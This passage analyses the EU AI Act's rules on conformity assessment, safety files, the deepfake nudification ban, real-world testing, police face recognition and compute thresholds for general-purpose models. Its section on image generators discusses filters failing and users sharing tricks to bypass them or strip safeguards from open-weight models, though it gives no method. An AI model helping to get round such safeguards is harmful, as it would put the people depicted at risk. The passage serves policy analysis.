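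The authority may grant the authorisation only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also inform the Commission and the other member states. If one of them objects within 15 days, or the Commission considers the authorisation unlawful, the Commission decides whether it was justified. Oddly, this exception therefore requires a public authority to assess an urgently needed system before release, while no authority has to assess an ordinary hiring tool.

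In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may use a system first and request authorisation during or after its use. They can do this for exceptional reasons of public security or when there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must immediately stop using the system and discard the results, though police may already have arrested someone because of them. For products under the laws in the first part of Annex I, such as medical devices, only the exceptions in those laws apply.

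### How many notified bodies are there?

The Commission has to publish a list of notified bodies and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 35*. Very few appear to have been designated under the AI Act by late 2026, and perhaps none for medical devices. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, explained in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that designation could begin only after the EU and the member states had adopted implementing acts. It thought this might happen in early 2027 if legislators acted quickly.

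Some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies, the organisations that assess high-risk systems, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. Germany's upper house cleared the way for the country's implementing law only in July 2026. The German TÜV association, whose members include large certification companies, then called for the rapid development of an effective designation process, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026). Team-NB and the TÜV association both represent organisations that would earn money from these assessments, but a shortage of notified bodies would also hurt the providers that need certificates.

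Private certifiers already sell related services. The British standards organisation BSI has launched assurance schemes that cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of language models and risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). These schemes may help a company prepare, but only a body designated under the Act can issue an Annex VII certificate.

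A designation also covers only certain kinds of AI. A body applies for particular products or biometric uses and for particular technologies, using a list of codes that the Omnibus added to the Act. A body with experts on image recognition may therefore be unable to assess a system based on a general-purpose model. This should keep bodies from certifying technology they do not understand, but it also means that any one provider will have fewer bodies to choose from than the total number designated.

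For products, the Omnibus allows notified bodies designated under other laws to assess high-risk AI before they are designated under the AI Act. They must already have shown, among other things, that they are independent and have suitable experts, and they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus's explanatory text describes this power as lasting for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the high-risk rules for products begin to apply. However, the article itself sets a deadline only for the application, so bodies that apply in time may be able to continue while they wait for a decision. Face recognition has no such interim arrangement, because no earlier EU product law designated bodies to assess it.

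### The dispute over self-assessment

The main objection to internal control is that it leaves nearly every judgement to a company that profits from a favourable answer. The CV company decides how much risk is acceptable, chooses the tests and then confirms that it has done both properly. Even an honest company can get this wrong, because a team that has worked on a tool for two years may believe in it and miss a weakness that an outsider would look for first.

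In 2021 Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius described the draft Act as "based on and entwined with" the New Legislative Framework, in a passage quoted by Jacobs and colleagues. Self-assessment under that framework suits toys better than hiring tools, because a buyer can often see that a toy has broken, while a rejected applicant cannot see how thousands of others were treated. Harm from a poor self-assessment may therefore go unnoticed for years. The Act also gives the applicant no individual right of redress, as Kaminski and Selbst observe, so it relies heavily on authorities to discover the problem.

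The Act justifies self-assessment partly on practical grounds. Recital 125 says that third-party assessment is important for high-risk AI, but cites professional certifiers' limited experience in this area and the different kinds of risk involved. It therefore makes self-assessment the general rule outside regulated products and biometrics, "at least in an initial phase". An engineer experienced in testing pressure valves is not necessarily qualified to detect discrimination in a hiring tool, and the provider usually knows its system better than an outside assessor does.

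Cost and speed also favour self-assessment. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that, for certain high-risk systems, compliance adds between €23,850 and €40,400 per system. A notified body charges fees to review work that the provider has to do anyway, and those fees matter more to a start-up than to a large company. If every provider under Annex III needed a certificate and few bodies could issue one, harmless and useful products would wait in the same queue as dangerous ones.

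Defenders of self-assessment can also point to liability. A provider that signs a false declaration remains responsible for it, and Jacobs and colleagues stress that the CE marking does not protect it against claims for a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. This gives the maker of lung-scan software a strong reason to check its work. The CV company has less reason to do so, because the directive provides compensation for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for a job that someone failed to get. Applicants would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination, and would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

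The argument that certifiers lack experience with AI should weaken as they learn more, and the Act allows for this. Article 43, as published on Springlex, lets the Commission require full or partial assessment by a notified body for the other uses in Annex III, including hiring, without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control has prevented or reduced risks, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The effect of internal control is hard to judge if few people ever look at the assessments, and a lack of capacity could delay change indefinitely, since certifiers have little reason to prepare for assessments that nobody requires.

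### Would outside reviewers catch more?

Notified bodies have a financial incentive to approve systems, because the provider normally chooses and pays the body, and one known for refusing certificates may lose customers. According to DATUREX's *Recital 126*, notified bodies must be independent, competent and free of conflicts of interest. They must also inform one another when they refuse a certificate, which makes it harder for a provider to try several bodies until one agrees. These rules reduce the problem, but providers still pay the bodies that assess their systems.

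A notified body can miss fraud, as happened with breast implants made by the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. The notified body, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, had assessed the company's quality system and visited it several times, but it announced its visits in advance and did not inspect the implants or the business records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that the manufacturer's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

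In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the medical device law of the time to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or inspect business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that when a patient can claim damages from one is a matter for national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

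The PIP case shows that a certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. It does not show that outside assessment is useless, because PIP deliberately deceived its assessor and would have faced even less of an obstacle without one. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to many manufacturers of medical devices at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones. Its rules on access to evidence are stronger, since the assessor can examine the training data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, look inside the model. An assessor that used these powers would be more likely to catch a provider that had hidden bad results than one that read only the documents it was given.

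An Annex VII assessment of the CV company's tool could have found that the old applications were unrepresentative, that the company had miscalculated the gap between women and men, or that it had repeated a test until the tool passed. The notified body could have refused a certificate for any of these reasons. It would have had a weaker case for refusal if the company had tested its tool carefully and honestly against a limit of 6 points, because the law sets no limit and the notified body would have had to defend its own view of how much discrimination is too much.

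## Who reads the safety file of a high-risk system?

A provider of a high-risk system must record its evidence in technical documentation, but usually does not have to send it to anyone. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, the provider must complete this file before placing the system on the market and keep it up to date. The file must be clear and complete enough for national authorities and notified bodies to assess whether the system complies.

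The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that providers should demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasonable request. If a system does not need assessment by a notified body and no authority asks about it, its safety file can therefore stay unread for as long as the system is on sale.

### What the file must contain

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents under nine headings, which apply as far as they are relevant to the system. Some of these items could help to show that a system is safe, while others only describe it:

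| Item | What goes into the file | Is it evidence of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purpose, version, hardware, user interface, instructions for use | No, only description |
| 2(a)–(c) | Development steps, design choices and trade-offs, architecture, computing resources | Mostly description, though the reasons for a trade-off show what the provider knew |
| 2(d) | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data | Partly, since poor data make a poor system likely |
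| 2(e) | Assessment of the human oversight the system needs | Partly, but Annex IV does not ask for proof that people catch its errors |
| 2(f) | Changes planned in advance, and how the system will stay compliant | Partly |
| 2(g) | Test methods, data and metrics, test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed | Yes |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Only description |
| 3 | Limitations, accuracy overall and for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Yes, if the tests support it |
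| 4 | Why the metrics suit the system | An argument that the test results depend on |
| 5 | The risk management system | Depends on how much the provider includes |
| 6 | Changes over the system's life | Only description |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied or, if none, the provider's own solutions | Indirectly |
| 8 | The declaration of conformity | No, it is the provider's own claim |
| 9 | The plan for monitoring the system after sale | No, it concerns the future |

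Item 2(g) is the most useful to a sceptical reader. The company with the CV-screening tool would have to include how often the tool rejected qualified women and men, and a responsible person would have to sign and date the report. The word "all" suggests that the report on the failed first version belongs in the file too, which would stop the company from including only the test it passed. Annex IV also requires the file to describe the steps in the system's development, so the company would find it hard to justify leaving out the first test, even if it argued that the retrained tool is a different system.

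Item 5 of Annex IV requires a detailed description of the risk management system, but a company could describe its procedures at length without explaining why it found the remaining risk acceptable. No other item in the annex expressly requires that explanation. A good file should include it anyway, because Article 11 requires the file to demonstrate compliance with Article 9, under which the remaining risk must be acceptable. The Commission can amend Annex IV to keep up with technical progress, so it may be able to add an item requiring the explanation without a new law.

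Under item 7, a provider must list the harmonised standards it has applied or, if it has applied none, describe its own solutions in detail. Listing standards is less work, but the reader learns less about what the provider did. If the standard on risk management lets providers set their own limits, as the draft does, an inspector won't be able to tell from the standard's name where a provider set its limit.

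### Who can open the file

If a high-risk system needs assessment by a notified body, that body reads the safety file before the system is sold. Anyone else entitled to see the file must request it.

Under *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* (ai-act-law.eu), a provider that receives a "reasoned request" from a national authority must hand over all the information and documents needed to demonstrate that the system conforms to the Act's requirements. These must be in an official EU language that the authority can easily understand. The provider must also give access to the system's automatically generated logs, if it controls them. An employer that runs the CV tool on its own computers may hold those logs instead.

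Market surveillance authorities can go further, because the European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to the documentation and to the provider's training, validation and testing data sets. They can get this access remotely, but only as far as they need it for their work. An authority could therefore repeat the CV company's calculations instead of trusting its report. Neither Article 21 nor Article 74 requires authorities to suspect a breach before they access the file, so they could apparently also choose files at random.

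The authority can obtain source code only through a reasoned request and under two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and it must have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. These conditions protect trade secrets, as does the authority's duty to keep what it obtains confidential. They also mean that a provider with a poor file can expect deeper scrutiny than one whose documents are sufficient.

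Even the source code may not show why a machine-learning tool rejects somebody, because the decision depends largely on the parameters, the numbers that the tool learned from its training data. Annex VII expressly lets a notified body ask for these as a last resort, but Article 74 mentions only source code. An authority might argue that its general powers also cover the parameters, and a provider might dispute this. The authority could still learn a lot without them by running invented applications through the tool and changing one detail at a time, such as a career break.

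The AI Office has similar access to the systems it supervises, such as a hiring tool that a model developer builds on its own model. Under changes the EU made in July 2026, the office can ask for information through a simple request, which the company may decline, or require it through a formal decision. In either case, the company can be fined for a false or misleading answer. The office can also order a company to preserve documents and explain its system, and it can copy records and question staff during an inspection.

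Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights have to request the file from the market surveillance authority. If an equality body made a request because it suspected that the CV tool discriminated against women, the authority would have to obtain the file from the company where necessary and without undue delay. The equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to approach the company directly.

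Another company may need the file. If a firm turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by giving it a new purpose, that firm becomes the provider and has to show that the system complies. The original provider must then supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

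None of these rules gives access to the file to an employer that buys the CV tool, an applicant the tool rejects, or a journalist who wants to investigate it. The employer receives instructions for use and can try to negotiate for more information.

### Ten years in the drawer

*Article 18*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the file "at the disposal of" national authorities for ten years after placing the system on the market. The same applies to its quality management documents, its declaration of conformity, and any decisions by a notified body. If the provider goes bankrupt or closes, national law determines how authorities can still get the documents. Banks and other financial institutions keep the technical documentation with the records they already hold under financial law.

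If the CV company starts selling its tool in January 2028, it must keep the file until January 2038. Article 18 does not extend this period if customers are still using the tool then. It also does not list the training and test data among the things a provider must keep, although Article 74 gives authorities access to them. An inspector in 2035 might find a description of the data and a signed test report, but not the data needed to check the report.

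Article 4a requires a provider that has tested for ethnic bias to delete the data on ethnic origin once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the data's retention period ends. This protects the people whose data the provider used, but a later inspector may have to rely on the provider's account of the result or run a new test with new data.

The duties to keep the file and to produce it on request take effect with the other rules for high-risk systems, in December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 21*. So no authority has yet been able to demand a file under Article 21, and we don't yet know how good the files will be.

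### What the public can see

*Article 49* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to register themselves and their Annex III systems in an EU database before sale. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. This duty does not cover products such as the lung-scan software unless they also have a use listed in Annex III. *Article 71* (European Commission) makes most of the database public and requires it to be easy to navigate and machine-readable.

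The public entry contains much less than the file. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the provider gives its contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the countries where it is available. The provider must also include a "basic and concise" description of the system's inputs and how it works, any certificate, a copy of the declaration of conformity, and the instructions for use. It does not have to publish its test reports, its risk assessment or the limits it set for itself. The instructions are the most useful item, because Article 13 requires them to include information for deployers about the system's accuracy. A reader of the CV tool's entry could therefore learn how accurate the company believes the tool is, but could not check the tests behind that figure.

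The European Commission's *High-risk AI systems*, a trial version of the database, shows how short such a description can be. The input for one employment system is "data of candidates", and for one education system it is "ABC". The 23 entries look like test data, so they don't show how real providers will behave, but Annex VIII sets no minimum length that would rule out "data of candidates".

Public authorities that use an Annex III system must also register that use and include summaries of their assessments of its effects on fundamental rights and, where applicable, on data protection. Private employers do not have to register their use. Someone rejected by a private company may not know which tool it used, and so may not know which entry to look up.

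Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a secure section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Unlike public entries, these leave out the description of how the system works, the certificate, the declaration and the instructions, so the authorities have to request the safety file to learn much about the system.

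It is unclear whether the duty to register has already begun. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but did not change the date for Article 49, which requires registration. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* treats the duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. A press report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* noted the same gap but said registration appeared to have moved to the second half of 2027. The later date makes more sense in practice, because the article that defines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027, and a provider cannot yet have the declaration of conformity it must upload.

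### Less paper for exempt systems and smaller firms

A provider that exempts its own Annex III system does not have to write an Annex IV file. It only has to record its reasoning, and authorities can request that record. The system's database entry contains only contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and which of the four conditions for an exemption the provider relies on. The Omnibus removed two items from the entry, the summary of reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale.

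For policing and migration systems, the entry omits even the condition the provider relies on for the exemption. An official who reads it in the secure section learns that the provider considers the system exempt, but has to ask why.

Smaller firms and small mid-caps that must write a file may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. Before the Omnibus, the Commission estimated that treating small mid-caps like smaller firms would make compliance easier for another 8,250 companies. The Omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies simplify parts of their quality management system, an option previously open only to the very smallest firms.

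The simplified form for small companies does not change what the provider has to demonstrate, and a start-up with ten employees can hardly produce the same paperwork as a multinational. But a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its software can do. A small company's CV-screening tool could process as many applications as a large company's, and an inspector would have less information for assessing it.

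### Does an unread file prove anything?

A sceptic could argue that the file proves little, because developers keep it without routinely submitting it and an inspector may never ask to see it. Authorities have limited time, and the public database gives them little information about which systems to inspect.

The opposing argument is that a provider has to write the file as if someone will read it, because someone might. Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025), in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*, call conformity assessment an "overarching accountability tool", and the file gives this accountability some substance. Employees who sign and date a test report have a personal reason to get it right. Writing down a trade-off may also lead a team to reconsider it, even if no outsider reads the file.

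The strength of the threat depends on the size of the fine and the chance of being caught. Providers that breach their main duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. If the CV company has a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine is €600,000. Mills reported a compliance cost of roughly €24,000 to €40,000 per system. At that cost, a company that cared only about money and faced no other penalty would comply only if it expected at least a 4% to 7% chance of the maximum fine, or a higher chance of a smaller one.

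The Omnibus gave small mid-caps the same lower limit, which cut the maximum fine for a firm with a turnover of €100 million from €15 million to €3 million. But providers have other reasons to comply, since an authority can take a system off the market and customers may leave a provider that has misled them.

The breast-implant maker PIP cheated despite visits from its notified body, which shows the limits of deterrence. But if the patient who sued was right, checking PIP's business records would have exposed the cheating. Records may not stop a company that is determined to cheat, but someone who reads them may be able to catch it.

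The file is likely to work best against careless providers, who may not run a test or consider a group of users until Annex IV requires it. It will do less against a provider that has carefully documented a lax limit. Once an authority asks, Article 21 requires the provider to hand over what is needed to demonstrate conformity. The authority can then judge whether the provider has met the affirmative requirement, but only after the system has been sold, and a provider that followed harmonised standards can rely on the presumption of conformity.

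Lawmakers could have required providers to submit the file before sale, much as Code signatories that develop the most capable models send the AI Office a Model Report. Authorities might then have received far more files than they could read. But even an unread copy would have preserved a record of what the provider knew on the day of sale, making it harder for the provider to improve the evidence after a complaint.

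## Where does the Act demand permission or safeguards in advance?

For most high-risk systems, an authority sees the provider's evidence only if it asks. In a few places, however, the Act forbids a step unless somebody has met a condition beforehand. Four provisions come closest to this, and they differ in who has to agree and in what happens if no answer comes:

| Provision | What must happen first | Who must agree beforehand | If no answer comes |
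|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on tools for sexual deepfakes (Article 5) | The provider builds in safeguards | Nobody | The provider can release the system |
| Tests in real-world conditions (Article 60) | The provider submits a plan | A market surveillance authority | The test can start after 30 days, if national law allows tacit approval |
| Live face recognition by police (Article 5) | The police apply for each use | A court or independent authority | The police cannot start, except in urgent cases |
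| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | The deployer assesses the effects | Nobody | The deployer can use the system |

### Image generators: a ban that depends on safeguards

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Digital Omnibus added both bans. They apply to a provider only once it places a system on the market or puts it into service, so they do not stop it from developing one. Deployers may not use any system to make such material. Someone who does so privately is not a "deployer" under the Act, so they fall under other laws instead.

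The ban is absolute for systems intended to make this material. It applies to a general image generator only if users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the output and correct any misuse that the provider observes or others report. The law firm Paul, Weiss concludes in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the ban therefore extends beyond purpose-built "nudifier" apps to general-purpose generative AI.

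Recital 12 of the Omnibus lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited output. This standard is looser than the article's, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" that output.

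The difference matters because no test can show that a filter never fails. Suppose a company's testers try 3,000 times to obtain a prohibited image and the filters stop every attempt. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If users make 200,000 such attempts a month, up to 200 images could get through, and more if users share tricks that the testers never tried. Neither the article nor the recital sets a maximum failure rate, so the company could argue that it has sufficiently reduced the likelihood, while a victim could reply that 200 images a month is not reliable prevention.

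Producing child sexual abuse material is normally a crime, even when the aim is to test a filter. The ban makes an exception where national law provides a defence, and Recital 13 includes legitimate compliance testing among the activities covered. A provider may therefore have to check what each country allows its testers to do.

### Who has to show that the safeguards work?

The word "demonstrably" in Recital 12 suggests that the provider needs evidence, but Article 5 does not require the provider to send that evidence to anyone or wait for a reply. An ordinary image generator is not a high-risk system, so it also needs no conformity assessment or Annex IV file. The provider alone therefore decides before release whether its evidence is sufficient.

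After release, the burden of proof appears to lie with the authority. The lack of adequate safeguards is part of what makes the system illegal, so an authority that alleges a breach has to prove that they were lacking. The Omnibus supports this reading for systems that the AI Office supervises. The office needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before opening an investigation, must give the company its preliminary findings before deciding, and may use information "necessary to prove an infringement". None of these rules expressly assigns the burden of proof, and a court could read them differently.

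In practice, a provider under investigation could still hardly claim that its safeguards demonstrably worked if it had no test results. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If experts disagreed about whether an image generator's filter was good enough, the generator would probably stay on the market. If legislators had instead banned every image generator until its provider demonstrated adequate safeguards, the same disagreement would keep it off the market.

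Recital 12 sets a higher standard for services that make intimate images of consenting adults. They should have reliable ways to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. The recital is fairly clear about what a provider should be able to show, but again it does not require the provider to show this to any authority before release.

Providers that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, more than twice the limits for breaches of the high-risk rules, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. People and organisations can also complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court. But providers do not yet have final guidance on which safeguards are adequate, because the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. When the Commission published its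 existing guidelines on prohibited practices, it noted that they are not binding and that the Court of Justice has the final say on what the prohibitions mean.

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. It sent these requests for information under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The requests may make the apps harder to find, but they do not require the apps' providers to prove anything.

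For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, including 46 women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images. "Gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudifier tool beside a politician's biography or portrait, featured 22 members.

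Shultz and colleagues criticise EU rules for acting only after the harm is done and for relying on victims to find and report the images. The new ban partly answers this by requiring safeguards from the day of release. But an authority may examine those safeguards only after somebody has complained about images that already exist.

They also want the rules to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The ban may not cover such misuse if removing a model's safeguards takes "significant technical modification". It is debatable whether running a ready-made script for ten minutes counts as significant. Recital 12 also lets the corrective measures depend on how the provider released the system, presumably because a provider cannot repair downloaded copies. The check before release is therefore more important for open models, but the Act does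 not make it stricter for them.

### Real-world tests: when silence means yes

If the company with the CV-screening tool wants to test it on real job applications before selling it, Article 60 of the Act requires the company to write a plan covering the test's aims, methods, places, people and duration. It must submit the plan to the market surveillance authority of the country concerned, which must approve both the test and the plan. The company must also register the test, which can last up to six months and may be extended by another six.

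If the authority does not answer within 30 days, however, its silence counts as approval. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, a law firm's copy of the text, also states that the company still needs an authorisation if national law does not provide for tacit approval. A company whose plan goes unanswered could therefore begin the test in one member state but not in another.

The 30-day rule protects companies from slow officials, but it shifts the risk of a backlog onto the people in the test. An authority with two reviewers who each need a week per plan can read about eight plans in 30 days. If twelve arrive at once, four tests could start without anyone having read their plans. According to Mishcon de Reya, the authority can still suspend, end or require changes to a test later, but it must give its grounds for doing so or for objecting to a plan.

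The Omnibus extended Article 60, which used to cover only the uses in Annex III, to products such as toys and medical devices. For machinery and other products that the Act leaves mostly to their own laws, it added a stricter rule, Article 60a. Member states may choose whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products. If they do, the provider and the authority must agree on a plan. Article 60a adopts many of Article 60's conditions but leaves out the one that treats silence as approval, so a provider that gets no reply cannot start. Regulatory sandboxes, the supervised programmes in which companies can develop and test AI before release, also require an agreed plan, so a provider cannot start there without a reply either.

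Approval under Article 60 covers only the trial. After a six-month trial with a few hundred applicants, the CV company can assess its own tool and sell it to employers across the EU without asking the authority again. Article 60 also does not require a trial before sale, so a company that wants to avoid the authority can test its tool on old applications instead.

### Live face recognition: permission for each use

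The Act bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watch list, unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. According to the European Commission's *Recital 33*, these are searching for certain victims of crime, including missing people, responding to certain threats to life or threats of a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says member states are permitted to use these exceptions, so police cannot rely on the Act alone.

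Suppose police want to scan faces at a railway station to find a kidnapped child. They must weigh the harm that could result from not using the system against its effects on the rights of everyone concerned, including other travellers. They must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, before each use they must then get authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding.

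In an emergency, police can start using the system without authorisation if it is effectively impossible to get it in time. Under the European Commission's *Recital 35*, they must then limit the use to the minimum necessary and request authorisation within 24 hours, explaining why they could not request it earlier. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. The recital sets no deadline for the court's answer, so the use could continue until the court responds.

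This is the strictest permission rule in the Act, but it has little to do with whether the technology is safe. A police force applies for permission and has to justify a particular search. How often the software mistakes one face for another is checked mainly in the conformity assessment.

The rule also covers only live identification, which Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) contrasts with identification from earlier recordings. Police who search yesterday's station footage for the same face are outside the ban, although their system still counts as high-risk.

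### Impact assessments: a form that needs no reply

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system listed in Annex III could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or price life and health insurance. A city council that buys the CV tool would therefore have to do this assessment, but a supermarket chain would not.

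The council must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the tool, who the tool is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them. It must also explain how staff will oversee the tool and what the council will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results, whereas the company that made the tool only has to send its results if the authority asks.

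But the council does not have to wait for a reply or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under Article 27, it could report a serious risk of discrimination, describe its complaints procedure and start using the tool, though other laws might prevent this.

The Omnibus made the assessment easier to complete. A deployer can cite or copy relevant parts of the assessment it has already done under data protection law, and the AI Office must provide a questionnaire template. This saves duplicate work but may encourage deployers to copy old answers without thinking about the new system. The duty begins on 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for Annex III systems.

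### Could the Act have required more?

None of these four provisions requires a developer to convince anyone else that its product is safe before selling it. Within the Act's rules for AI systems, that requirement applies mainly to high-risk systems that need assessment by a notified body.

Legislators made police wait for a binding decision, and in July 2026 they left tacit approval out of the new rules for testing machinery. They could have used similarly strict wording for the sale of hiring tools or the release of image generators.

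Authorities might not have been able to review every high-risk system. Courts can handle requests for live face recognition because the permitted purposes are few and judges are used to deciding whether police may intrude on people's privacy. Reviewing all high-risk systems would require many more decisions, and some member states have been slow to set up the authorities that would make them. If legislators had added a 30-day limit to avoid delaying products, many systems might have been approved only because authorities hadn't responded in time.

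A wider requirement would also need a stronger justification. Recital 14 of the Omnibus acknowledges that the intimate-image ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It justifies the ban partly on the grounds that the ban is narrow and requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures from providers whose systems have other purposes. But the EU requires prior authorisation for medicines, so such interference is not ruled out where the possible harm is serious enough.

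The case for going further is strongest for image generators. The harm is well documented, testers can measure how often safeguards fail, and legislators have already decided that the output is unacceptable. They could have required the providers of the most widely used generators to submit test results to the AI Office and wait for its approval before release. This would be harder for hiring tools, because officials would also have to decide how large a gap between women and men is acceptable.

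## What does the Act require of the most capable general-purpose models?

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. But the Act's articles do not expressly require developers to show before release that the remaining risk is acceptable. That commitment comes from a voluntary code of practice. The articles put a clearer burden of proof on a developer earlier, when it claims that its model does not belong in the regulated class.

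### How a model enters the class

The Act's definition of systemic risk, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the models.

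High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. No single test measures them, so the European Commission's *Article 51* uses computing power as a stand-in. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, or basic calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

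The threshold is a hundred times higher than the one the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, however much computation its training took.

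### The compute of an invented model

Suppose a company plans a language model with 120 billion parameters and wants to train it on 12 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that such models process. For large models that use all their parameters on every token, the guidelines give this approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to adjust the model during training. The result is 8.6 × 10^24, 14% below the threshold.

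However, the company must also count other computing that makes the model more capable. Suppose that 2 trillion of its tokens are synthetic text, selected from 10 trillion that an older model of the same size wrote, and that the company has not published any of it. The guidelines count the computing spent on all 10 trillion, including the discarded text. Generating text takes only the first two operations per parameter:

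| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 × 120 billion × 12 trillion | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic text | 2 × 120 billion × 10 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The law therefore presumes that this model has high-impact capabilities. When the company counts the computing used for training, it can leave out safety tests and failed experiments that taught its staff something. If it trains a small model to imitate a large one, it can also leave out the training of the large one. So a small model could gain much of a large model's ability and stay below the threshold. The rules for the most capable models would then apply to it only if the Commission designated it.

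The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30%. A company that honestly estimated 8.6 × 10^24 could therefore use 1.1 × 10^25. But it must track its actual use and notify the Commission if it finds that it will cross the threshold.

### Notification and the right to object

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Providers reserve computing power long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate how much they will use for training before the main training run starts. The notification must state the estimate and how the provider reached it, but need not include any evidence that the model will be safe.

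The company can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark scores or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. If it disputes the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, its arguments must "manifestly" call that presumption into question. It cannot rely on a plan to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as a reason to exempt the model. The company's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

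In this procedure, doubt counts against the developer, as it would under the affirmative safety requirement that Wasil and colleagues proposed. But a developer whose argument fails can still release its model, with additional duties. A developer can also succeed by showing that its model is less capable than the best models, without showing that it is safe.

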